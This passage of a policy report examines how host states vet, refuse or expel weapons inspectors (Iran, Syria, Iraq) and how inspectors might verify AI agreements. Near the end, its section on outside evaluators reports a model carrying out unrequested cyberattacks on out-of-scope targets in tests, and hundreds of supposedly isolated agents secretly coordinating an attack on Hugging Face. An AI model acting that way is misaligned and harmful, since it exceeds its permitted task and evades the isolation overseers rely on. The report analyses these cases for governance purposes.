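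Inspectors from a rival state could tell their own government what they saw. OPCW inspectors are not allowed to, but the host cannot check what they say once they are home. Controlling the camera will not protect a secret that a single glance would reveal, so the host needs to cover the object or keep inspectors out of the room.

### What past leaks have in common

None of the leaks or alleged leaks from the inspections in Iraq depended on an inspector leaving a site with forbidden notes or photographs. They involved hidden antennas, a possibly disloyal interpreter and an Iraqi document that a US Army office put on the internet.

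This sample is small, and it is biased because a host cannot complain about a leak it never discovers, and a government that discovers one may prefer not to tell its rival what it lost. The cases still suggest that controls at the gate address only part of the problem. The OPCW's rules on storage, need-to-know access and the handling of information by other governments could have helped with a case like the internet publication, but they would have been much less useful against a hidden antenna.

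### Proving a violation without an independent record

Suppose a chemical inspector sees drums labelled with the name of a nerve agent ingredient. She asks the host to photograph the labels, the host refuses, and the drums are gone the next day. She can describe the drums and record the refusal in her report, but the host can say she misread the labels. A photograph taken with her own camera might have settled the matter.

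The refusal is still evidence, though usually not proof. For illustration, suppose that 10% of such disputes involve a real violation. Guilty hosts refuse a photograph 80% of the time, and honest hosts with something else to protect refuse 20% of the time. After a refusal, the probability of a violation is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

The refusal has tripled the probability that the host is guilty, which is a good reason to look further, but the host is still more likely to be innocent. A refusal would be much stronger evidence of guilt if honest hosts almost never refused, so honest hosts that refuse photographs without good reason make it easier for a guilty host to refuse them too.

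When the host cooperates, a joint record, such as a print its own escort made and signed, is better evidence than an inspector's secret photograph. The host government can't easily call the joint record a forgery or complain that the inspector broke the rules to get it. But a guilty host has the most to gain from refusing to make one.

The lack of an independent record probably matters less when two rivals inspect each other. Washington could act on the word of its own officers without a photograph, and would need one mainly to persuade allies and the public. The OPCW has to convince governments that did not send the inspectors and may be friendly with the accused. Those governments need stronger evidence, but the confidentiality rules may let them see only a less sensitive version of it. The IAEA had a similar problem with Libya's weapon drawings, when secrecy obliged two weapon engineers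 to say less in public than they knew.

A sealed copy could reduce this drawback. Under START I, the two sides stored impounded equipment so that neither could reach it alone. They could have stored a memory card with more detailed photographs in the same way and opened it only if a dispute arose. The host would not have to hand over the pictures after every visit, and it could not secretly destroy them. It could still break the seal or refuse to open the container, but inspectors would then have clear proof that it had withheld evidence. A sealed copy would not help if the host refused to take the photograph at all.

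## States that removed or refused inspectors: Iran and Syria, 2007 to 2026

Since 2007 Iran has several times used its right to reject IAEA inspectors to keep out people who knew its nuclear programme well. Syria obstructed the OPCW from 2021 by withholding a single visa.

### The 38 inspectors of 2007

On 23 December 2006 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1737, which required Iran to suspend uranium enrichment and imposed sanctions. Twenty-five days later the IAEA received a letter in which Iran objected to 38 inspectors it had previously accepted, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). Iran also rejected ten people the Agency had proposed to replace departing staff.

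Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors from Nations in Support of UNSC Resolution* (2007) reports two reasons an unnamed Iranian diplomat gave for barring inspectors. He accused a Belgian inspector of leaking confidential information to other countries and the media. Leaking would be a legitimate reason to refuse someone, but he offered no evidence. He also said Iran would bar inspectors whose countries supported the UN Security Council resolution "until they make a U-turn in their policy", a condition no inspector could meet. Taken literally, the rule covered Russians and Chinese too, because all 15 Council members had voted for the resolution. Outsiders couldn't check how Iran applied the rule, because the IAEA treats the details of designation as confidential.

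Fleming (2007), in *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran*, said the IAEA still had enough inspectors to do the work. The 38 were less than a fifth of the more than 200 inspectors that, by the diplomat's count, it had put forward for Iran. Mark Fitzpatrick, an analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, thought Iran was calibrating its response and keeping harsher measures for the next UN resolution, according to Electricity Forum's *Iran bars 38 IAEA nuclear inspectors*.

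Iran reduced the number of inspectors it would admit just as the IAEA came to depend more on them. In the same month, Iran was installing centrifuges in its main enrichment plant and declined to let the IAEA monitor the plant remotely. The IAEA agreed to rely on frequent visits instead until the plant had more than 500 machines. By 17 February Iran had installed two cascades of 164 machines and had nearly finished two more, which would bring the total to 656.

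### Two more inspectors in 2010

On 10 June 2010, the day after the Security Council tightened sanctions again, Iran objected to two more inspectors, this time saying they had misreported what they saw. The IAEA said in *Inspectors in Iran* (2010) that it had full confidence in them and that the disputed report was "fully accurate".

Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said Iran had accepted both replacements the IAEA nominated, according to The Daily Star's *Iran claims right to vet IAEA inspectors*. If so, Iran used the rule roughly as its drafters intended. But a replacement who may be just as well trained hasn't seen what the plant looked like the year before. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano (Excerpts)*, Amano said that Iran's repeated objections to inspectors with experience of its nuclear facilities hampered inspections. The Washington Times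 (2010) reported that Iran had by then barred more than 40 inspectors in four years.

The United States argued that Iran's conduct fell under the clause on repeated refusals, which allows the Director General to refer a case to the IAEA's Board. Three other governments accused Iran of "trying to intimidate the agency", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report*. Their charge also concerned the remaining inspectors, who had a reason to word their next report more gently after seeing two colleagues lose access following an unwelcome one.

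### The 2015 deal's nationality clause

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under Annex I, Iran was to increase the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150 within nine months of implementation, and to "generally allow" inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations.

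Although the clause didn't mention Americans, it let Iran exclude them without rejecting them one at a time, because Iran and the United States have had no diplomatic relations since 1980. It also let Iran exclude Canadians, because Canada had broken off relations in 2012. Citizens of most other countries gained a presumption of acceptance that the safeguards agreement didn't give them. The presumption was weak because the word "generally" left room for exceptions and Iran kept its ordinary right to object to individuals.

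The clause affected only who could enter Iran. The United States still had a seat on the IAEA's Board and received the Agency's reports. That access mattered little in 2015, when Washington had just made a deal with Iran, but it later became Iran's main argument against inspections.

### The enrichment specialists of September 2023

The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year. On 14 September 2023 Britain, France and Germany announced they would keep sanctions that were due to end that October. The same day, 63 IAEA members criticised Iran's lack of cooperation, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran withdraws further IAEA inspector designations*. Two days later Iran withdrew the designations of several inspectors.

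The IAEA lost about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran, counting another inspector whom Iran had removed shortly before. Grossi said the removed inspectors had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". He called Iran's decision disproportionate and unprecedented, though formally permitted.

The inspectors were French and German, according to *IAEA Inspectors Whose Designation Was Withdrawn by Iran Are French, German*, a report by the Iranian news agency Tasnim. Tasnim did not say how it knew, and Grossi's statement did not include nationalities. If Tasnim was right, the removals were hard to reconcile with the 2015 clause, because France and Germany both had diplomatic relations with Iran. Iran could answer that the other side had stopped keeping its part of the deal.

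Nasser Kanaani, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, said Iran removed the inspectors in response to "misuse" of the IAEA's Board by the United States, Britain, France and Germany, according to Axios' *IAEA*. He cited Article 9 of the safeguards agreement as the legal basis. In his published remarks, he did not accuse any of the inspectors of spying, leaking or writing false reports.

In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023), the four Western governments demanded that Iran reverse the decision immediately, but they promised only to respond in light of further reports from Grossi. By November 2024, access for specialists had become a subject of negotiation. After Grossi visited Tehran that month, the IAEA reported that Iran would consider accepting four more experienced inspectors.

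### Iran after the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety, according to a Persian text of Grossi's latest report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the Agency.

By November 2025 inspectors had returned and inspected many of the undamaged facilities, the IAEA (2025) told its Board. Some accounts wrongly limit these visits to the Bushehr power plant. Inspectors had not regained access to the bombed enrichment sites. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister had agreed on inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding detailed reports on Iran's uranium.

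The IAEA stopped its work again when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Since then it appears to have inspected only the Bushehr power plant, which it visited in September and October. The plant runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, far below weapons grade.

In June 2026 Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which the IAEA would supervise the dilution of Iran's enriched uranium. Grossi said of the inspections, "This is going to happen," in ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (2026). A day earlier, Iran's foreign ministry had denied that inspectors were scheduled to examine the bombed sites. On 8 July, Trump declared the memorandum over. In August, Iran's nuclear chief said inspectors could not enter damaged facilities without an approved protocol for wartime conditions,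 according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026).

Iran's case for refusing inspectors now rests largely on who would read their findings. In a note published by the state broadcaster IRIB in November 2026, its mission in Vienna argued that the United States would inevitably learn the findings as a member of the IAEA Board. The mission saw no firm guarantee that Washington would not use them for further attacks. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said the request to visit damaged sites was "likely aimed at assessing the effectiveness of American weaponry", according to The Straits Times' *Iran rules out UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites until war ends*. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American reward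 of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

Iran has reason to worry that inspections could expose its uranium to attack. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to report the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment of Iran's uranium. Before the June 2025 strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, which could be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. A report giving the location of that uranium would be very useful to anyone planning to bomb it. Excluding American, French and German inspectors would not solve this problem, because even an honest Brazilian inspector would send her findings to IAEA headquarters, and the Agency would report to a Board on which the United States sits.

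But the same secrecy would hide the diversion of uranium to a weapon, and the IAEA says it can no longer conclude that none has taken place. Iran's argument also doesn't explain all of its refusals. The IAEA repeatedly sought access to the Tehran Research Reactor and did not get it, though the reactor's location has been public for decades. Gharibabadi made access to damaged sites depend on a permanent end to the war and on Washington meeting Iran's conditions, so better protection for the findings would not be enough to get inspectors into those sites.

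Grossi maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran replies that it hasn't suspended the agreement but cannot carry it out normally while under threat. Grossi has offered to take account of Iran's legitimate safety and security concerns, perhaps by revising the Cairo procedures. In his report, he encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return.

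The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) fully supported the IAEA's "professional, independent and impartial work". That addresses a charge of bias against the IAEA, but not what the Board's members might do with a report. As a compromise, inspectors could confirm the total quantity of uranium to the Board and leave the records of its location under seal in Iran. The governments most worried about a secret bomb would probably find that hard to accept.

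Iran may also again use its right to refuse individual inspectors. Its ambassador in Vienna told the Board that Iran would reconsider admitting designated inspectors and judge each inspection request separately, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026) by Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah. A member of the Iranian parliament's presiding board has called Grossi an "undesirable person" whose entry would harm national security, as Trend's *Iranian MP says allowing IAEA chief into country would threaten security* reported.

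### The visa Syria refused

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Its weapons declaration had gaps, and in 2014 the OPCW formed a Declaration Assessment Team to resolve them with Syrian officials. The two sides had held 24 rounds of consultations by February 2021. Syria then refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and the OPCW would not hold the next round without that person.

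Syria and Russia said the absence of one expert was no reason to stop the talks. The OPCW held that a state under investigation should not choose its investigators, much as Butler had argued when Iraq expelled the Americans. Syria's legal case was weaker than Iran's because Security Council Resolution 2118, adopted in 2013, required Syria to accept the personnel whom the OPCW or the UN designated.

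The IAEA had handled Iran's refusals differently in 2007, when it protested but carried on with the remaining inspectors. This preserved access but allowed Iran to remove specialists again later. The OPCW defended the principle but lost the consultations, a result that may have suited Syria. By 2023 the OPCW had made some concessions and was sending a smaller team for limited work.

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. The OPCW's Director-General met Syria's new leaders in Damascus two months later, and from March 2025 his teams visited suspected chemical weapons sites, including some that Assad's government had never declared. The old government therefore had something to hide from the assessment team. This makes an innocent reason for refusing the visa much less likely, though it doesn't rule one out.

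### Whether the remedies worked

The IAEA's Directors General reported Iran's refusals of inspectors to the Board, and the reports of 2007 and 2010 also went to the Security Council. The Board passed no resolution on Iran in 2010, although the United States was arguing that the refusals had gone too far. In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The grounds were wider non-compliance with safeguards, and by then the IAEA had lost access to most sites.

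The Board may have hesitated to penalise Iran for removing inspectors partly because pressure tended to bring more refusals. Iran objected to inspectors in 2007 and 2010 after sanctions, removed others in 2023 after Western criticism, and cancelled the Cairo procedures on the day of a Board resolution.

In April 2021 the OPCW's member states went further and suspended Syria's voting rights, because it had used chemical weapons and had not declared everything it possessed. The visa refusal continued. The Security Council had promised in Resolution 2118 to impose measures if Syria did not comply, but Russia could veto them.

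### Telling a security objection from an obstructive one

It is hard to tell why a state objects to a specialist. Iran's removal of enrichment experts in 2023 would look much the same whether it wanted to keep its centrifuge designs secret or to weaken inspections. The timing and the stated reasons are more informative. A government that removes inspectors two days after a diplomatic defeat and blames other countries' policies is probably applying pressure.

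An inspectorate can also test an objection by offering a replacement with the same expertise but a different nationality or employer. A state that distrusts a particular person, or that person's government, should be willing to accept the substitute. If it refuses several in a row, it is objecting to the expertise. Iran's 2010 objections look more defensible by this test than its 2023 ones, at least if Salehi was right that Iran accepted both replacements. But a state that keeps accepting replacements and then removing them can prevent any inspector from gaining experience.

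Requiring states to give reasons for rejecting inspectors would be of limited help. Iran gave reasons in 2007 and 2010, and the IAEA had no way to make it prove them. A minimum number of accepted inspectors is easier to enforce because nobody has to judge the host's motives. The 2015 deal set such a minimum, but it counted a newly trained inspector the same as one who had spent years inspecting Iran's enrichment plants. If the deal had also set a minimum for enrichment specialists, Iran's removals in 2023 would have been a breach if they left fewer specialists than required, whatever Iran's reasons.

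## Inspectors for AI: proposals and first practice, 2021 to 2026

No treaty yet gives inspectors the right to check another country's AI, so rules on who could serve as an inspector exist only in proposals. These generally cover what inspectors would examine in much more detail than how a host country could accept or refuse individual inspectors. This gap matters because a government can greatly weaken inspections by removing a few specialists, as Iran showed.

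### What inspectors would examine

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, wrote about weapons. His main example is a rule that a human must decide when a military drone fires. An inspector who read all of the drone's software could check this, but would also learn most of its secrets. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests dividing the drone into parts:

1. The owner opens the subsystem that releases weapons to inspectors, as a "verification zone".
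2. Secret or irrelevant parts, such as the operating system and fuel management, stay closed. Inspectors assume that these "quarantine zones" contain AI.
3. Inspectors trace where commands to the weapons come from. If a closed part can send them, inspectors cannot rule out AI control. If they come only from open parts and lead back to a human, the drone complies.
4. All commands pass through a software checkpoint, which gives inspectors one fairly short piece of code to read.

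This resembles managed access, except that the host decides what to cover while designing the drone, before inspectors arrive. Mittelsteadt acknowledges that existing weapons aren't built this way and that opening code to inspectors creates a cybersecurity risk. Inspectors could instead look for AI chips in the weapons subsystem, which would reveal less. But ordinary processors can also run AI, so he recommends looking for chips only as a first check.

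Later proposals concentrate on the data centres where companies train AI models on thousands of specialised chips. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, draw partly on Mauricio Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification. They describe inspections at three kinds of site:

- At data centres, inspectors would compare chips' identifiers with a declared inventory, read logs of what the chips had done and look for tampering.
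- At chip factories, they would estimate output from the floor area and the number of machines, and check sample chips for any monitoring features the parties had agreed on.
- At AI developers, they would review code, interview staff and check whether the company was carrying out the safety measures it had promised.

Wasil and colleagues expect cheats to hide chips, falsify logs or move the work to an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. Visits to developers would be the best way to find out what a company was doing, but they would also expose the most secrets, because inspectors would read code and question the people who wrote it. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting access so that inspectors could rule out a prohibited training run without seeing exactly what the chips were working on.

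The simplest verification method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is for international inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Most of the more sophisticated methods in the paper, such as chips that report their own location, need years of research. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If so, an agreement reached soon would put more foreign inspectors inside data centres than one reached a decade later.

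AI inspections might also need inspectors in many places. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, so watching only the largest data centres would not be enough.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think the number of chips is the main problem with human inspectors. They cite a study that found Nvidia alone shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023. An inspectorate with 100 inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would need about four months to spend one minute on each of those chips, or about 20 years if checking each chip for tampering took an hour. Harack and colleagues would therefore use people for an initial check of each data centre, for new checks after maintenance or a challenge, and for random visits.

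An inspector walking through a commercial data centre sees the layout, equipment and cables she came to check, and seems very unlikely to notice anything highly sensitive. This makes AI hardware easier to inspect than a missile. The risk to secrecy is greater if the same building serves the armed forces, so Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI chips away from military equipment.

Inspectors can learn more from records of chip use than from seeing the chips. According to Daley, monitors who studied how a country used its chips could learn how quickly it could mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did national security work. Harack and colleagues would give some of this work to "assessors", who would judge compliance from code, data or models inside a tightly controlled facility. Assessors would need more expertise than inspectors who count chips, and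 would give hosts more reason to worry.

### Who would send them and who could refuse them

Mittelsteadt refers to "third-party" inspectors. Wasil and colleagues allow for national or international inspectors, leave the design of an inspectorate to later research, and don't discuss vetting, nationality or escorts. Daley proposes a technical secretariat, run jointly by the United States and China, which would compare records of chip use with other evidence and ask for managed access if something looked wrong.

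The most specific rules are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI much more capable than humans would probably cause a catastrophe. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site inspectors representing both the United States and China.

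MIRI's draft makes nationality a qualification for inspectors, as the IAEA did for work on bomb designs. The IAEA did this to get people who already knew the secret, whereas MIRI wants each rival to see for itself. MIRI's inspectors would have much more power than those at Votkinsk, who could watch missiles leave the factory but could not stop it from making them. A Chinese inspector in California, for example, could withhold approval from an American company's training run or demand changes to it. The draft's article on training has no procedure for the host to accept or refuse that inspector.

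Like the missile monitors, AI inspectors would probably have to live near the site, because a large data centre could start several runs of 10²² calculations a day. MIRI's draft estimates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to perform that many calculations. At the same rate, 1,000 chips would take less than three hours. A host could reasonably want more freedom to refuse resident inspectors than visiting ones, and START I gave hosts that freedom.

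The draft would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the site. Staff of the treaty's technical body could examine training data only under supervision, with a log of what they looked at and protection against copying.

Under a separate rule for challenge inspections, the inspected state and the requesting state must both approve everyone on the team, and the technical body would help maintain lists of approved inspectors. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes these visits as neutral. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving it. Chemical inspectors may not search departing staff, but the power makes more sense at an AI site because someone could carry out a trained model on a small drive.

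The paragraph on challenge inspections sets no deadline for approving inspectors and no minimum number that a state must accept. It also doesn't stop a state from withdrawing its approval of inspectors once it knows an inspection is coming. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses all three problems. These gaps may matter little in the bilateral draft, because an Executive Council of the United States and China must unanimously approve each challenge inspection. The text doesn't exclude the suspected country from the vote, so that country could block the inspection.

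Another version of the treaty appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. This version's Article X makes the inspectors officials of a new international agency and lets a majority of the agency's Executive Council order a challenge inspection. A suspected state could no longer block the visit with its own vote, but the team would still need its approval, so refusing inspectors would become the obvious way to delay or prevent an inspection. The majority vote would be much more useful if inspectors were accepted by default unless the state refused them by a deadline.

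Under both versions, inspectors are to pass on only information relevant to the treaty. But in the bilateral draft, the technical body must give everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Under a separate article, governments would not gain access to models they did not train. Companies would have to submit their training code to the technical body before a monitored run, so a French company would have to expect both governments to see its code even if no inspector leaked it. Iran makes a similar complaint about the IAEA's reports.

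The If Anyone Builds It website's version, *Article IX*, would also let the agency interview researchers, monitor where they work and keep "embedded auditors" in organisations it considered high-risk. An auditor who spent months in a laboratory would learn about its people and plans as well as its computers. Under the article, reports should keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible, but there is no rule on how a state or laboratory could object to a particular auditor.

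### Daley's test of what monitoring reveals

Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability, because he thinks it is not enough for inspectors to promise to ignore what they were not sent to see. Evidence of compliance must be separable, by technical and institutional means, from everything else the monitoring could reveal. The inspected state must also be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Filterability extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control from what a monitoring method collects to the whole system.

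Suppose two countries agree to declare every training run above a certain size. A device in each data centre reports once a year whether an undeclared run has taken place. The report reveals little else, but it may come months too late. The inspecting country therefore asks for daily reports that also give the share of chips in use. A year of these would show when a laboratory started and finished its experiments and how often its equipment failed. Combined with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, they might indicate when its next model was due. The host also has to consider what better software could extract from the same records in ten years.

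Daley proposes that the technical body state which adversary it is guarding against, then test how much information leaks after repeated questions and after someone combines the answers with other data. The body would also limit how long it keeps records and give the host auditable evidence. He notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that this could work against a determined state. No such rule could control what intelligence agencies learned by other means.

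Daley also expects the trade-off between assurance and espionage to get worse with time. A host that fears leaks will share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can use that doubt to demand more access, which gives the host more to fear. Better sensors may not help, because software that spots a violation can also infer more about everything else. Daley is persuasive that the trade-off would worsen, but it is hard to say by how much, since nobody has yet run such a system between rival states.

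Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors use a tool from cryptography and keep a hash of the code they have checked, which is a short string of characters computed from it. They cannot work out the code from the hash. If the owner later changes even a small part of the code, its hash will be completely different, so inspectors can detect the change without taking any code home. They still need to be sure that the code they hashed is the code the machine runs.

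Harack and colleagues describe a related method for large sets of records. The host first hands over hashes of all its records, which commit it to their contents. The inspectors then choose a few records, and the host reveals those in full. If the host has altered any of them since, the hashes will not match. New START's warhead counts followed the same order.

Human inspectors do badly on Daley's test because a host cannot check what they remember the way it can audit a machine's log. People are still needed to check that the monitoring device works as promised and that nobody has added a hidden connection to the building. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where computers would analyse sensitive records and release only agreed results. This would shift inspectors' work away from examining secrets and towards examining the equipment.

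According to Harack and colleagues, inspectors cannot reliably check the most advanced chips after manufacture, so rivals might have to design and build the monitoring hardware together, as the United States, Russia and the IAEA tried to do with a plutonium detector. Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC would probably resist letting foreign inspectors watch production of their own leading chips, because they depend on trade secrets to stay ahead of competitors.

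### Finding and keeping qualified inspectors

An AI inspectorate would compete for staff with the companies it inspected. Fewer private employers are competing to hire chemical and nuclear inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and say senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for these figures, but the bottom of the engineers' range is almost four times the top of the inspectors', so there would still be a gap if the estimates were well off.

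The OPCW also limits inspectors to seven years' service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already makes it lose expertise. They expect AI to change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so an inspector who served seven years would see about three to 14 rounds of change and need constant retraining. The inspection rules would need revising too, whereas the chemical convention's 1997 procedures still largely work. A list of approved equipment would be especially hard to keep current if every member state had to agree to each update, as in the OPCW.

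A limit on service creates a problem for hosts too. After seven years, an inspector might have visited every leading laboratory in several countries, and any of those laboratories could offer her several times her old salary. A secrecy agreement like the OPCW's, which ends five years after an inspector leaves, might last long enough for AI, where a technical secret can lose its value within a year or two. But a company could still benefit immediately from hiring someone who knew its rival's current plans.

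Governments or companies could lend experts to the inspectorate and keep paying them. This would solve the pay problem, but UNSCOM's experience suggests that hosts would doubt the experts' loyalty. There may also be few experts to lend. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large computing budget to develop a leading model, according to a note to the treaty text of If Anyone Builds It. The pool of possible inspectors is larger, because inspecting a model doesn't require the ability to build one. But if only a few hundred people could recognise a well-hidden violation, a state could keep most of them out with few objections.

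Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose relying first on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would investigate anomalies on site and routinely visit the most important facilities. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector. This system would need fewer inspectors, but they would spend more of their time on difficult cases, where expertise matters most.

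Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments first oversee AI laboratories in their own countries, while preparing for an international inspectorate. A government would then gain experience of inspecting AI before it had to let a rival do so.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, mostly by choice. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the institute used a version without OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse. In 29.2% of runs in a simulation, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task. The evaluators had access to a version that the public does not, and the unflattering result still became public. But such tests reveal much less about how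 a company trained a model than about what the model does.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated more intrusively after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR could hardly have established this without detailed internal records. Like a challenge inspection, the investigation followed a suspected failure, but METR had no treaty right to enter and would have needed OpenAI's cooperation.

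In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could notice things a short test would miss, much as monitors stationed at a missile factory learned its routines.

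Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that included external auditors. The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). If companies pick their own evaluators under such an arrangement, they can avoid critical ones without having to object to anyone. If they can also edit the evaluators' reports, the public may learn little from embedded evaluators. A government could instead keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them to companies, and give each company a limited right to refuse people with a conflict of interest.

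Experience with these evaluators is a poor guide to how a company would treat inspectors from a rival state. METR is American, like OpenAI, and Britain is a close American ally. A Chinese evaluator who asked for the same internal records would raise espionage concerns that METR did not.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but they are still far from arranging inspections. In September 2026 Washington announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Even a warning that can't be checked can be useful, because the government that receives it may be able to protect its own systems.

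MIRI sets out a path on which the United States and China would open secure channels between officials well before agreeing to a treaty. They would then notify each other of major training runs, and later test verification methods together while negotiating limits. The incident channel fits near the beginning of that path and does not give either country a right to inspect. No arms control talks were announced at the Shenzhen summit in November. The two countries would still have to negotiate any right to inspect each other's AI facilities, including who could carry out the inspections.

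## Whether foreign inspectors could be cleared for classified AI programmes

The owner of a commercial data centre can admit a foreign inspector on whatever terms the two sides agree. If the armed forces also use the building for classified work, the government has to decide how much of that work the inspector may learn about.

American law makes it almost impossible to give a security clearance to an official of a rival state. But it lets the government disclose particular secrets to foreigners it has not cleared, which is probably the more useful precedent for AI inspections.

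### What a clearance requires

The basic American rules are in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 12968* (1995). Before people can see classified information, they must

1. pass an investigation of their background
2. have a need to know the particular information
3. sign a nondisclosure agreement.

A background investigation is hard to carry out on a foreign official. Applicants must let investigators see their bank, credit and travel records for as long as they have access to classified information and for three years afterwards. But a Chinese official's bank is in China, and American investigators could not interview her neighbours without the Chinese government's permission. The Chinese government could supply information itself, but it is her employer, and its influence over her is what the investigators would be worried about.

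Even a thorough investigation wouldn't help much, because the order requires loyalty to the United States and "freedom from conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". Officials of another government have a conflicting allegiance by definition. Staff of an international body are supposed to be neutral, but their home governments may still be able to pressure their families. Under the order, officials must resolve any doubt in favour of national security by refusing access.

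Under the order, someone who already holds the information decides whether another person needs it for an authorised government function. Checking compliance with a treaty could count as such a function. But if host officials made that decision during an inspection, they would be deciding what evidence inspectors needed to detect violations by the officials' own government. The treaty would have to specify in advance what inspectors could see, as New START did for the front sections of missiles.

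The duty of secrecy is the hardest to enforce. A government can dismiss or prosecute an employee who breaks a nondisclosure agreement, but foreign inspectors usually have legal immunity, so the host can do little more than expel them. If an inspector comes from a rival state that wanted the secret, her own government probably won't punish her either.

### What American law allows non-citizens

Non-citizens do not qualify for a clearance, according to *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* by DCSA, the Defense Department agency that handles clearances for contractors. A non-citizen with a rare skill may instead get a limited access authorisation, which covers one project and ends with it. It goes no higher than Secret, the level below Top Secret.

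The 1995 order adds two restrictions. The person may see only what the United States could release to their country of citizenship, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of their life. Both restrictions would probably exclude a Chinese AI specialist who moved to California five years ago.

The authorisation is also meant for people working for the United States. A Defense Department checklist, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2025), excludes anyone who represents a foreign government or another entity. Treaty inspectors always represent one or the other, so they would be ineligible however trustworthy they were. The obstacle is more political than legal, because an agency head can make exceptions to the order's rules on non-citizens to serve substantial national security interests, and a President could rewrite those rules.

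Congress has been stricter about the nuclear weapons laboratories. Since 15 April 2025, American law has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Ambrose (2024) described the provision before it passed. In *NDAA*, Los Alamos National Laboratory told outside researchers that it would withdraw physical and computer access from already approved citizens of these countries.

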